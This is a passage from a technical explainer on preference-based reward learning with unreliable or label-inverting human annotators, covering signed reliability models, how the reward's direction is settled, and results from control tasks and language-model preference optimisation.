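The division also makes the reliabilities change quickly at the start. When all the raw values are 0.01, lowering one of them by 0.01 takes that annotator from full trust to none, and lowering it by 0.02 completely reverses their labels. The gradient is about 100 times larger than without the division. This may be why, in a simulation without a policy, the reliabilities separated early and the inverter's reliability settled within the first few dozen of 400 steps. The optional cap is useful here because a few unrepresentative labels could otherwise change an annotator's sign.

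The confidence weights in part 3 reduce the influence of random annotators. Suppose a random annotator's reliability has fallen to 0.26, while the two reliable annotators are at 1 and the inverter is at −1. Without the weights, the random annotator's labels affect the reward about a quarter as strongly as a reliable annotator's. The weights make this effect proportional to the square of the reliability, which reduces it to about 7%. The inverter keeps full influence because the weight depends only on the absolute value of the reliability.

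Parts 4 and 5 are separate because the weights depend on the reliabilities. If a single loss updated everything, training could lower that loss by reducing the weight of any annotator whose labels fit badly. An inverter's labels fit worst while their reliability is still positive, so training would pull the reliability towards zero, where the method would ignore the labels instead of reversing them. Using the unweighted loss for the reliabilities prevents this.

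The method gives each annotator one number for all of training, which suits an annotator who always inverts. Hosseini and colleagues also simulated one who inverted at random, as in the correctness channel. The estimated reliability was close to zero when this annotator inverted half the time and slightly positive when they inverted a quarter of the time. The signed model therefore handles occasional inversion by reducing the annotator's influence. It can't identify which answers were inverted, and the channel can do so only where the reward model already predicts the answer confidently.

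### Which parts of the method matter

Hosseini and colleagues tested these parts by adding them one at a time on the simulated walking task, with a crowd of two reliable annotators, two random ones and one inverter. The full method reached a score of about 950 after 300,000 training steps and stayed there. Without the confidence weights, the score levelled off near 550. They attribute this to the random annotators, whose labels kept shifting the reward.

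They also replaced the signed reliabilities with a correctness channel, which they call Dawid–Skene, and kept the same reward network. After 200,000 steps, the Dawid–Skene version scored about 400, while the full method scored above 800. The Dawid–Skene version eventually levelled off around 850, then became unstable and dropped to about 700 near the end.

| Version | Score on the walking task |
|---|---|
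| Signed, with tanh and division but no confidence weights | Levels off near 550 |
| Correctness channel | Levels off around 850, later drops to about 700 |
| Full TriTrust-PBRL | About 950 from 300,000 steps onwards |

This is evidence for the full method, but not necessarily for the signed formula over the channel. The channel did far better than the signed model without confidence weights, so the weights appear to matter more than the choice of formula. A channel that suppressed random annotators equally strongly might close the remaining gap. The channel's slow start also fits the mathematics, because on an evenly balanced pair a label's effect on the reward is proportional to 2q − 1, which stays small until the correctness probabilities q have moved well away from one half.

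The experiment covers one task and one crowd, in which random annotators outnumber the inverter. The confidence weights would matter less in a crowd with no random annotators. Every signed version updated reward and reliability separately, so how much the separate updates contribute is unknown.

### A faster update for ranking problems

BoRaEM, which Shejole and colleagues presented in August 2026, fits the same signed formula to a fixed list of items, but uses EM instead of gradient descent. The logistic function normally prevents a simple solution for β, so BoRaEM adds a hidden Pólya–Gamma variable to each comparison. Given these variables, the log-likelihood is quadratic in β, so its maximum has an exact formula.

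Let d be the current reward of the reported winner minus that of the reported loser, so d is negative when a label contradicts the current scores. BoRaEM first calculates the expected value of each hidden variable:

κ = tanh(β × d / 2) / (2 × β × d)

If β × d is zero, κ is 1/4. The worker's new reliability is then

new β = ½ × (sum of d) / (sum of κ × d² + 1)

The 1 in the denominator comes from a prior assumption that reliabilities are spread around zero. It pulls the estimate towards zero when a worker has few labels.

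Suppose a worker has labelled ten pairs whose current scores differ by 2, and starts at BoRaEM's default reliability of 0.8. Every κ is then 0.21. If nine labels agree with the scores and one contradicts them, the sum of d is 16 and the new reliability is 8 / 9.3, or 0.86. If only one agrees, the new reliability is −0.86, and if five agree, it is zero. A worker can therefore go from 0.8 to −0.86 in a single update, whereas gradient descent would need many small steps.

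Such large moves are risky for workers with few labels. If a worker has given only one label and it contradicts a gap of 2, the update takes their reliability from 0.8 to −0.55. The next fit of the rewards then reverses that label because it disagreed with the model. The prior doesn't prevent this, because it favours reliabilities near zero, not positive ones.

Once the reliabilities are fixed, the best rewards solve a system of linear equations. BoRaEM alternates between updating the reliabilities and the rewards several times, then recalculates the hidden variables and repeats. After each round, it also rescales the rewards to a standard size and adjusts the reliabilities to match. On the FaceAge data, BoRaEM took 6.6 seconds, compared with 0.9 for plain Bradley–Terry, 83 for HBTL and 138 for CrowdBT.

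Shejole and colleagues prove that each round of EM increases the likelihood, and that any local solution within a round is close to the best one for that round. The second result requires every reward to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so two rewards can differ by at most 0.2. Even at that gap, a worker with β = 1 is right only 55% of the time, so the result covers only items that are almost equal. The second result also requires the number of comparisons to grow in proportion to the number of workers times the number of items. For FaceAge, that product is about 37 million, roughly 150 times the number of comparisons in the data set. The proof doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, but ordinary crowdsourced data are unlikely to satisfy its conditions.

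The simulations are therefore better evidence that BoRaEM works. In the simulation with 500 workers, BoRaEM, HBTL and CrowdBT all ranked the items well, while plain Bradley–Terry failed. BoRaEM also performed better than CrowdBT when there were fewer than 4,000 comparisons, or about eight per worker.

### Adding bad annotators to real data

Shejole and colleagues added simulated bad workers to the FaceAge data, following a procedure from *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), the paper that introduced FactorBT. They added between one and eight simulated workers for every ten real ones, so simulated workers made up at most 8 in 18, or 44.4%, of the enlarged crowd. Each simulated worker labelled about as many pairs as a real one.

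They ran the test separately with workers who answered at random, workers who favoured one side of the screen and workers who inverted their answers. A fourth version combined all three in equal numbers. At the highest level, inverters made up 44.4% of the crowd when they were the only type added, but only 14.8% in the combined version.

BoRaEM, HBTL and HTCV consistently produced the best rankings as the number of bad workers grew. CrowdBT and FactorBT came next, ahead of plain Bradley–Terry and two other methods that don't estimate reliability. Each result is an average over ten random sets of simulated workers and ten random starting points, so it is unlikely to depend on one unusual set of workers.

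A signed model has no term for a preference for one side of the screen. But if the better item is on the left in half of the pairs, a worker who always picks the left will get a reliability near zero. FactorBT estimates the side preference directly, which would be more useful for a worker who judges some pairs properly and picks the left on the rest.

On the reading passages, all the methods that can reverse labels also held up well, and plain Bradley–Terry again deteriorated. The results for FactorBT are less clear, because Shejole and colleagues list it among the robust methods for that data set and, a few lines later, among those that perform much worse when there are spammers and malicious workers.

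The injected inverters never outnumber the real workers in these tests, and most of FaceAge's screened workers were probably reliable. The results therefore support signed models for crowds with a large minority of inverters, but they don't cover crowds where inverters are the majority.

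## How to decide which direction is the true one

From the labels alone, a signed model can identify which annotators agree with one another, but not which group is right. Every fit has a counterpart that fits the labels equally well, with all the rewards negated and the reliable and inverting annotators swapped. A policy trained on the wrong one would pursue the worst behaviour instead of the best.

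### Two fits with the same predictions

If we replace every reward r with −r and every reliability β with −β, the signed model's probability that an annotator prefers A to B becomes

σ(−β × (−r(A) + r(B))) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

The minus signs cancel, so every predicted probability and the loss stay the same. This direction ambiguity also affects the correctness channel, because replacing r with −r and q with 1 − q only swaps the two terms of its formula.

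Suppose two annotators, Ann and Ben, judge the same 1,000 pairs of clips of a walking robot. Ann always picks the clip in which the robot is more upright, and Ben always picks the other one. Two explanations fit these choices equally well. Either standing upright has a high reward, Ann is reliable and Ben inverts, or lying down has a high reward, Ben is reliable and Ann inverts. Another 1,000 pairs wouldn't settle which is true, because they would fit both explanations too. Nor would a third annotator who sides with Ann, since both of them could be inverting.

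The same problem arises with a single person. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation and wants to infer what that person values. They split the person into a reward R and a planner p, which turns a reward into behaviour. The negative planner, −p, does whatever p would do if the reward were negated:

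(−p)(R) = p(−R), and therefore (−p)(−R) = p(R)

A perfectly anti-rational agent with the negated reward behaves exactly like a rational agent with the original reward. For example, someone who walks to a café and orders coffee may want coffee, or may want to avoid it and always choose the action that least serves their goals.

The second explanation sounds far-fetched, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule it out. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and negating both the planner and the reward adds very little to its length. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which observation alone cannot supply.

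They also prove that any reward fits any behaviour if the planner can be arbitrary. The signed model avoids most of this problem by assuming that every annotator responds to the same reward gap, multiplied by one number per annotator. Under the right conditions, the direction is the only important question left.

### What the labels can determine

Hosseini and colleagues state those conditions in a theorem about the signed model. It assumes that the model is correct and that we know every annotator's answer probabilities exactly, as we would with unlimited labels. Leaving out random annotators, it requires that:

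1. The comparisons connect all the items, so that a chain of compared pairs leads from any item to any other.
2. Shared pairs connect all the annotators. Two annotators are linked if both have judged the same pair and its items have different rewards, and a chain of such links must lead from any annotator to any other.

Any two fits with the same predictions are then related by

new r = a × r + b, and new β = β / a

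where a is any number except zero. The constant b has no effect on preferences, and a positive a changes only the scale. A negative a reverses the direction. Dividing the reliabilities by the largest absolute value, as TriTrust-PBRL does, leaves only a = 1 and a = −1.

The logistic function always increases, so two fits give the same probability only if they give the same product of reliability β and reward gap. For any one annotator, the new gaps therefore equal the old gaps times a fixed factor, the old β divided by the new β. If two annotators have judged the same pair, that pair has only one new gap, so their factors must be equal. The second condition extends this equality to all annotators, so they share a single factor a. The first condition lets us add up the gaps along a chain between any two items, so a applies to the whole reward.

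The argument fails if annotators label disjoint pairs, because no shared pair forces their factors to be equal. Suppose Ann has compared only A with B, and Ben only B with C. We can reverse the sign of Ben's reliability and move C from above B to the same distance below it without changing any prediction, Ann's reliability, or the scores of A and B. So if each item has its own score, each annotator can have a separate direction.

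The second condition is stricter than necessary for a fixed list of items. Suppose Ann compares A with both B and C, and Ben compares B with C. Ann's factor also determines the new gap between B and C, so Ben's factor must match hers if B and C differ in reward. A closed loop of comparisons can therefore replace a shared pair, and a developer can connect annotators without paying for the same comparison twice. This is less useful in control tasks, where the same clip may never recur.

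Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover their control tasks, where only the shared reward network connects the annotators. The signed model can fail in this case, as in the earlier example of speed and smoothness, where only the inverter judged smoothness. A linear reward model fits the inverter's labels equally well with a smoothness weight of −2 and a reliability of 1, or with a weight of 2 and a reliability of −1. If training starts with a positive reliability for every annotator, it will settle on the first solution, and no other annotator's labels contradict it. The signed model then does no better than equal weighting, even though most annotators are reliable.

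### How a reliable majority settles the direction

When the labels fit both directions equally well, the choice depends on where training starts. The revised version of TriTrust-PBRL starts every reliability at 1 and every reward at zero. This leads to the true direction if reliable annotators outnumber inverting ones, leaving random annotators out of the count.

At the start, every predicted gap is zero and every predicted probability is one half, so each label pushes the reward towards the reported winner with a force of 0.5. On a pair with a true gap of 2, a reliable annotator picks the better item 88% of the time, so their average push towards it is 0.38. An inverter's average push is −0.38, and a random annotator's is zero. With three reliable annotators and one inverter, the pushes add up to 0.76, so the reward starts to grow in the true direction.

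The reliabilities don't change in this first step, because every predicted gap is still zero. Once the reward has moved, the inverter's reliability falls below zero, so the inverter's labels also push the reward in the true direction. This makes the reward more accurate and the inverter easier to identify.

If three of the four annotators invert, the same process produces the reversed reward with an equally good loss, and gives the one reliable annotator a negative reliability. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that starting every reliability at 1 implicitly assumes that most annotators are trustworthy. Even when that assumption holds, the fit can reverse by chance if labels are scarce, which may explain the apparent reversals in their simulations with the fewest labels.

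A large random initialization breaks this process because the reward network begins with confident predictions that are unrelated to the truth. Even a reliable annotator contradicts about half of them. If the network predicts reward gaps of 2 in arbitrary directions, the predicted rate of agreement with each annotator is 88%, but the actual rate is only 50%. Every annotator therefore looks random, and each reliability falls by an average of 0.76 times the step size.

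In TriTrust-PBRL, the raw reliabilities start at 0.01, so a small decrease can make them all negative. The reward network would then learn from the reliable majority's labels in reverse, and its rewards would end up reversed. This explanation is inferred from the update formulas, but it fits the test results well.

### Tests of the starting point

Hosseini and colleagues tested the choice of direction on simulated data, without training a policy. They ran 200 random seeds for each group of annotators and counted a run as correct if the learned reward's correlation with the true reward exceeded 0.5. With three reliable annotators and one inverter, training found the true direction in 100% of runs that started from zero, but in only 36% of runs with a large random start. With one reliable annotator and three inverters, the rates were 0% from zero and 62.5% from a large random start.

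If we negate the true reward, a crowd with one reliable annotator and three inverters becomes one with three reliable annotators and one inverter. The 62.5% figure therefore suggests that, from a large random start, about the same share of runs with a reliable majority ended in the fully reversed direction, which is worse than choosing the direction by coin toss.

Another test varied the size of the random start, again with 200 seeds per setting. The table shows how often training found the true direction. The first column gives the root mean square of the predicted gap before training.

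| Typical starting gap | Three reliable, one inverting | Two reliable, one inverting, one random | Three reliable, one random | One reliable, three inverting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 92% | 100% | 5% |
| 1.4 | 34.5% | 34.5% | 13% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 16% | 28.5% | 0% | 81.5% |

The crowd with three reliable annotators and one random one contains no inverters, yet training never found the true direction from the largest start. We would expect this if all the reliabilities turned negative together, although some of these runs may have learned little.

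Hosseini and colleagues consider gaps of 0.25 to 0.5 closest to what an ordinary network would produce with their clips of 50 time steps, so ordinary starts are fairly safe here. But a clip's reward is a sum over its time steps, so longer clips could produce larger starting gaps unless the starting reward is set to zero. When they varied the length from 10 to 200 steps and adjusted the learning rate to match, the version that starts from zero still found the true direction in every run with a reliable majority.

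The first version of the paper mentioned the need for a reliable majority only in a footnote, and its algorithm gave the reward network random starting values. The revised version sets the starting reward to zero and discusses the majority condition as a limitation. Anyone using code based on the first version should check the size of the predicted gaps before training.

The widest test covered all 66 ways of dividing ten annotators into reliable, inverting and random ones, with 100 runs for each. Reliable annotators outnumber inverters in 30 of these mixtures. In those 30, training found the true direction in about 99% of runs that started from zero and about 57% of runs with a large random start. Reliable annotators must outnumber inverters, but they don't have to be a majority of all annotators, so a mixture of four reliable, three inverting and three random annotators meets the condition.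 With five reliable annotators and five inverters, the two groups cancel out, so only chance could decide the direction.

### A majority of people or of labels

The condition compares numbers of annotators, but crowdworkers often contribute very different amounts. TriTrust-PBRL adds up the loss over labels, so someone who supplies 300 labels has six times as much influence on the starting reward as someone who supplies 50. If eight reliable annotators give 50 labels each and two inverters give 300 each, the inverters supply 600 of the 1,000 labels, and the first updates would favour the reversed direction even though 80% of the annotators are reliable. The condition may therefore need to require a majority of labels rather than of people. This is an inference from the update formula, not an experimental result.

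Jin and colleagues' loss averages over each annotator's labels first and then over annotators, so each person starts with the same total weight. This prevents a few prolific inverters from deciding the direction, but it gives a person with five labels as much influence as one with 500, which adds random error.

Consistency matters as well. Suppose seven annotators are right 55% of the time, two inverters are right 5% of the time, and all nine supply the same number of labels. The seven push the starting reward in the true direction with a strength of 7 × 0.05, or 0.35, while the inverters push against it with a strength of 2 × 0.45, or 0.90. The fit would start in the wrong direction even though the seven are a majority and supply most of the labels. A better measure than a headcount is the sum, over all annotators, of each one's number of labels multiplied by (accuracy − 0.5). But the developer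 can't calculate this sum without already knowing who is right.

### Settling the direction with outside evidence

Using evidence from outside the crowd is safer. For example, the developer can use a trusted annotator, such as a member of the project team, who they know is right more often than wrong. Fixing that person's reliability at 1 rules out the mirror-image solution, in which it would be −1. However, training could still start towards the reversed reward and get stuck there, treating the trusted person's labels as mistakes.

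The developer can fit the model as usual and then check the sign of the reliability it assigned to a trusted annotator. If the sign is negative, multiplying every reward and every reliability by −1 corrects the direction without changing the fit. The trusted annotator's comparisons must overlap with everyone else's, or at least cover the same kinds of behaviour. Otherwise, the sign shows the direction only for that annotator's part of the data.

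A prior is another option. Suppose the developer believes, before seeing any labels, that each annotator has a 95% chance of being reliable and a 5% chance of inverting, independently of the others. If the fit gives three annotators positive signs and one a negative sign, the odds that it has the right direction are

(0.95³ × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05³) = 19² = 361 to 1

A prior that gives every annotator the same chance of being inverted is a form of majority rule. If there are only two annotators and they always disagree, each is equally likely to be the inverted one. The prior is also overconfident if one fault in the labelling page could have inverted several people's answers.

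A prior is more useful when it distinguishes between annotators. If an expert has 99-to-1 odds of being reliable and three anonymous workers each have odds of 1.5 to 1, the odds still favor the expert by about 29 to 1 when all three workers disagree with the expert. The developer can also put the prior on the reward. If the model can only give walking speed a positive weight, it can't learn a reward that penalizes speed.

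Anchor comparisons, introduced earlier as a test of individual annotators, can also settle the direction. The developer runs the fitted reward model on the anchors, which takes no annotator time, and negates the model's rewards if it gets most of the anchors wrong. This requires only a few anchors because the developer is making one choice for the whole data set, not one for each annotator.

If the correctly oriented reward model would match each anchor with probability 0.9, its mirror image would match each with probability 0.1. With five anchors, the majority picks the wrong direction only if the correctly oriented model would miss at least three, which has a probability of

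10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

or about 0.9%. With nine anchors, the figure is about 0.09%. The table gives the risk for less accurate models too.

| Number of anchors | Model matches 70% | Model matches 80% | Model matches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 22% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 16% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 9.9% | 2.0% | 0.09% |

(Chance of choosing the wrong direction, calculated on the assumption that the model's errors on different anchors are independent.)

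Anchors that share an irrelevant cue break the independence assumption. If the right answer is the longer one in all nine anchors, a model that has learned to prefer long answers will get them all right, even if it has learned the wrong direction for quality. A model that matches only about half the anchors, such as five of nine, has probably learned too little to be useful in either direction.

Hosseini and colleagues leave external anchors to future work, but related evidence comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's behaviour. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan routes through a grid, while also inferring what those people wanted. They note that the network can't distinguish someone who maximises a reward from someone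 who minimises its negative, and they tested two remedies. One starts the network as a near-perfect planner, which acts as a prior that people are mostly rational. The other first trains it on tasks where the reward is known, much like using anchors.

An agent planning with the inferred reward obtained 86.4% of the maximum reward with the near-perfect start and 89.5% with known rewards, averaged over 12 kinds of simulated person, most of them biased or erratic. Without either remedy, it obtained 2.6%. A reversed reward should give a strongly negative score, but the scores without a remedy were close to zero for every kind of person. The network seems to have learned almost nothing useful without a remedy, so the remedies did more than fix the direction. The known rewards covered 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that a handful would be enough.

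In preference-based reinforcement learning, the developer should check the direction before the policy trains on the reward, because a reversed reward would fill the next batch of clips with bad behaviour. The reward model is least accurate at this stage, so the first check needs the most anchors. If the model would match only 70% of the anchors when its direction is correct, using nine anchors still leaves a 10% risk of choosing the wrong direction. The developer should repeat the check after later batches, when the model has been trained on more labels.

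One set of anchors is enough only if the same choice of direction applies to all the data. If separate groups of annotators label medical and legal questions, the fit could be right for one subject and reversed for the other, and pooling the anchors might produce a close vote that hides this. Each subject then needs its own anchors, and the developer should negate the reward only for the subject whose anchors contradict the fit, along with the reliabilities of the annotators who labelled it. In the example of speed and smoothness, a few pairs of clips that differ only in smoothness would reveal the inverter.

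## What experiments show in control tasks and language models

A signed model that learns the right reward is still of little use if the policy trained on that reward behaves no better. Hosseini and colleagues tested policies trained with TriTrust-PBRL on four simulated control tasks, where a program computes the true reward and can score the finished policy exactly. Language-model researchers have no such score, so they mostly rely on automatic judges. They also seldom know which of their annotators, if any, invert their preferences.

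### How the control experiments work

TriTrust-PBRL takes everything except reward learning from PEBBLE, so PEBBLE's two main techniques affect all the results. Before anyone compares clips, the agent explores on its own, which gives the annotators varied behaviour to judge. Whenever the reward model changes, the program recalculates the rewards for the agent's stored experience. In a test on a simulated four-legged robot with 1,400 comparisons, *PEBBLE* (2021) found that recalculating rewards significantly improved performance, and that adding the exploration phase sped up learning and improved the final result.

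Both techniques should help a signed model. Varied clips tend to have larger reward gaps, so the model can identify an inverter sooner. Recalculation replaces the wrong rewards that the agent stored before the model estimated the inverter's reliability as negative.

The annotators are programs that choose between clips according to the true reward and a rationality coefficient β. They follow B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark that allows only coefficients of zero or more. Hosseini and colleagues added a coefficient of −1. The reward gaps between whole clips are often large, so the answers are nearly deterministic.

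In three of the tasks, three of the four annotators are reliable and the fourth either inverts its preferences or answers at random. Each annotator labels a separate set of pairs. The results are averages over ten random seeds. Hosseini and colleagues compared TriTrust-PBRL with PEBBLE, which weights all labels equally, RIME, which filters labels by their loss, and MCP, which blends labels. They also trained a policy directly on the true reward as a ceiling for the other methods.

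### Results with three reliable annotators

In Sweep-Into, a robot arm has to push an object into a target area, and success is rare until the arm has learned most of the movement. When the annotators included an inverter, TriTrust-PBRL's policy succeeded in about 85% of attempts, compared with 100% for the policy trained on the true reward. RIME levelled off at roughly half of TriTrust-PBRL's success rate, while PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero.

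The inverter may account for little of the missing 15 percentage points. Learning a reward from comparisons can reduce performance somewhat even when every annotator is reliable, and neither of the two crowds on this task consists only of reliable annotators.

In Cheetah-Run, a simulated animal earns reward at every time step for running fast. With one annotator inverting preferences, TriTrust-PBRL reached a return of about 800, and RIME came second with about 570. From the middle of training, TriTrust-PBRL performed about as well as the policy trained on the true reward. The environment's frequent rewards don't protect the other methods from inverted preferences, because their policies train only on the reward learned from the annotators.

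Door-Open requires the arm to grasp and turn a door handle. Hosseini and colleagues report that TriTrust-PBRL kept a high success rate when the annotators included an inverter, while PEBBLE's success rate fell sharply. On all three tasks, TriTrust-PBRL assigned positive reliability values to the reliable annotators and a negative value to the inverter.

The methods differed less in performance when the fourth annotator answered at random. On Sweep-Into, every method learned something. RIME improved faster at first, but TriTrust-PBRL overtook it and finished closest to the true-reward policy. On Cheetah-Run, TriTrust-PBRL took the lead only in the second half of training and matched the true-reward policy by the end. It also did well on Door-Open. Its estimated reliability for the random annotator stayed near zero throughout.

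These results are good evidence that a signed model protects a policy from an annotator who consistently inverts their preferences. The protection matters most on Sweep-Into, where PEBBLE made progress with three reliable annotators and a random one, but not with the same three and an inverting one.

### What an inverter adds when labels are scarce

The fourth task, Walker-Walk, comes closer to measuring the value of the inverter's information. Hosseini and colleagues used five annotators in various mixtures and gave each mixture a total of 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 or 5,000 comparisons. They trained five policies for each combination of mixture and total.

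Crowds with four or five reliable annotators and no inverter did fairly well with 500 comparisons and mostly stopped improving by 2,000 to 3,000. A crowd of two reliable annotators, two random ones and an inverter started at about half its eventual score but did about as well as those crowds by 2,000 to 3,000. When a third random annotator replaced the inverter, the crowd needed 3,000 to 5,000 comparisons to reach a high score. Where inverters dominated, scores didn't improve with more comparisons as they did in the other crowds, which is what we would expect if training had converged on the reversed reward.

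An inverter can shorten training by supplying more useful labels. If five annotators share 500 comparisons equally, each supplies 100 labels. Dropping the inverter leaves only the reliable annotators' labels as useful evidence, while flipping the inverter's labels adds another 100.

| Crowd of five annotators | Useful labels after dropping the inverter | Useful labels after inverting | Increase |
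|---|---|---|---|
| Four reliable, one inverting | 400 | 500 | 25% |
| Three reliable, one random, one inverting | 300 | 400 | 33% |
| Two reliable, two random, one inverting | 200 | 300 | 50% |

(Calculations, treating an inverted label as equal in value to a reliable one.)

The scores match this count only roughly. Replacing a random annotator with an inverter raised the score at 500 comparisons by an average of 98 points across four matched pairs of crowds. Much of that comes from the pair with two reliable annotators in each crowd, where the gain was 270 points. The gain averaged about 41 points across the other three pairs.

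Five runs per crowd are too few to measure differences of this size precisely. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 150, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of 95, and the average of four such differences would have a standard error of 47. The gain of 98 would then be about two standard errors, and the 36-point gain at 1,000 comparisons would be less than one.

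### The comparison with dropping the inverter

RIME and MCP evaluate each label separately, without using the annotator's identity. Their poor results with a consistent inverter therefore don't show that inverting that annotator's labels is better than discarding them. Among the competing methods, only the correctness channel can invert all of an annotator's labels, and Hosseini and colleagues included it in a single ablation on Walker-Walk.

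The paper describes no run of the obvious baseline, PEBBLE trained only on the three reliable annotators' labels. This would be easy to add to a simulation, where the experimenter knows who inverts. A second useful baseline would be TriTrust-PBRL with every negative reliability set to zero. It would identify inverters in the same way as the full method but ignore their labels, so the difference in scores would measure the benefit of flipping those labels rather than ignoring them.

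Without these baselines, a random annotator is the best available substitute for a discarded one. TriTrust-PBRL gives a random annotator a reliability near zero, so their labels have little effect, though they still disturb the reward slightly while the reliability is falling. Discarding the inverter would therefore probably do somewhat better than the crowds with an extra random annotator, and the 98-point gain on Walker-Walk probably overstates the advantage of inverting the inverter's labels over discarding them.

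Results on Cheetah-Run suggest that recovering an inverter's signal can have almost no advantage over discarding the inverter's labels. With three reliable annotators and a random one, TriTrust-PBRL matched the policy trained on the true reward, so the three reliable annotators had supplied enough information. Discarding an inverter's labels should have worked about as well. TriTrust-PBRL's lead of some 230 points over RIME therefore mostly reflects the damage that the inverter did to RIME's reward model, which discarding those labels could also have prevented.

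The case for inversion is less settled on Sweep-Into. Losing a quarter of the labels could matter there, because an early mistake in the reward can prevent the arm from ever producing a successful clip. An experiment that used a few hundred comparisons and excluded the known inverter would answer the question for this task.

The signal from the simulated inverters is also unusually easy to recover, since they invert almost every answer throughout training. Hosseini and colleagues tried weaker inverters, with coefficients of −0.5 and −0.25, and the estimated reliabilities settled at negative values, but these tests used only synthetic data without a policy. A person who inverts only one criterion, or who notices the mistake halfway through, would be harder to model with a single number.

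### RE-PO: inversion inside language-model training

*RE-PO*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, applies the correctness channel to DPO and three similar training methods. The language model replaces the reward model, and RE-PO fits the channel by expectation-maximisation, as described earlier. In this case, p is the probability of the reported answer under the model's implicit reward, q is the annotator's correctness probability, and h is the resulting probability that a label matches the true preference. After each batch, RE-PO moves each annotator's q a tenth of the way towards the average h of their labels in that batch.

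The paper mainly presents this as a way of down-weighting suspect labels, but it can also invert them. In the DPO version, the net force towards the reported answer on the reward gap is h − p. Some algebra shows that this is positive when q is above one half and negative when q is below it, whatever the model predicts. For example, if the model gives the reported answer a probability of 0.3, the label pushes towards that answer with a force of 0.49 when q is 0.9, and away from it with a force of 0.25 when q is 0.1.

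RE-PO therefore inverts the labels of an annotator it rates as unreliable. A single suspicious label from an annotator rated reliable still pushes towards the recorded winner, but much more weakly. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks only for a category number. The recorded winner gives the right number and then continues with a long series of unrelated problems, several answered wrongly, while the loser adds only a short explanation. RE-PO gives this label an h of about 0.037. At q = 0.9, such a label would still push towards the recorded winner, but with a force of only 0.03.

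An inverter's q can fall below one half fairly quickly. Suppose the language model assigns 80% probability to one response in every pair and the annotator always picks the other. Starting from RE-PO's default of 0.9, q drops below one half after 14 batches that contain the annotator's labels.

The direction ambiguity applies here too. DPO normally starts with identical trained and reference models, so every implicit reward is zero and every p is one half. At q = 0.9, each label then pushes towards the reported winner with a force of 0.4, so the majority of labels determines the initial direction, much as in TriTrust-PBRL. Two of the other training methods, SimPO and CPO, have no reference model, so the starting model's preferences also affect the initial direction. *RE-PO* warns that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to trust wrong labels. Its proof that the estimates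 converge to each annotator's true reliability assumes that the model's preferences are already correct.

### What RE-PO's results say about inverters

RE-PO's largest reported gains come from data without annotator identities, built on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of language-model preferences. RE-PO treats all the labels as coming from one annotator, so its single shared q can't distinguish an inverter from anyone else. On AlpacaEval 2, where an automatic judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model and adjusts for length, RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B.

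The gain for Mistral-7B depends heavily on the settings. The default starting reliability and update speed gave a win rate 7.0 points above plain DPO. Seven other combinations gave win rates between 30.1% and 33.4%, which is 1.6 to 4.9 points above plain DPO. The default was the best of the eight on the same benchmark used for the headline result, so the improvement on new data will probably be smaller.

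The MultiPref experiments are more relevant, because RE-PO could estimate a separate reliability for each of 227 annotators. Compared with plain DPO, RE-PO raised the win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B, and the gains were similar with a different automatic judge. However, a run on the same data with one reliability shared by all annotators would be needed to show how much of the improvement came from knowing who gave each label.

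We also can't tell whether RE-PO inverted any annotator's preferences. Some annotators get low reliability estimates whether everyone starts at 0.80 or at 0.99. *RE-PO* describes them as down-weighted but doesn't report how many fell below 0.5, where the method begins to invert preferences.

Another test simulated two annotators of known reliability. The researchers gave each a copy of labels derived from UltraFeedback, whose accuracy they had established using GPT-4o's judgments. They left one copy unchanged and added increasing noise to the other. RE-PO's estimates closely followed both annotators' true reliabilities. This is evidence that RE-PO can identify an unreliable annotator, but the paper presents it as a test of declining reliability and doesn't compare inverting that annotator's labels with dropping them.

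### RGPO: inversion when people judge the same pairs

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, called reliability-guided preference optimisation (RGPO). It estimates reliability from the votes alone, before any training, so it needs several people to judge the same pair.

RGPO estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator, which is a table of how often the person reports A, B or a tie for each possible true preference. It alternates between using these tables to infer the true preferences and using the inferred preferences to update the tables. It then drops the pairs inferred to be ties and trains the language model on the inferred winner of each remaining pair.

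This first stage can invert an annotator. Leaving ties aside, suppose two annotators are right 90% of the time and a third is right 10% of the time. If the first votes for A and the other two vote for B, a majority vote favours B. But the third annotator's vote for B is evidence for A, and it is as strong as a vote for A from a reliable annotator. If A and B are equally likely to be better before the vote, the probability that A is better is

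(0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.90

RGPO's second stage can't reverse an inverter's votes. It weights each training pair by how far the pair's annotators agree, counting each vote in proportion to the annotator's reliability score. These scores are never negative, so an inverter's vote for B counts as a weak vote for B, even though the first stage treated it as evidence for A. The table shows the result for the same three annotators.

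| Votes (reliable, reliable, inverting) | Inferred winner | Confidence in the winner | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B | A | 99.9% | 0.70 |
| A, A, A | A | 90% | 1.00 |
| A, B, B | A | 90% | 0.00 |

(Calculations from RGPO's formulas, leaving ties aside.)

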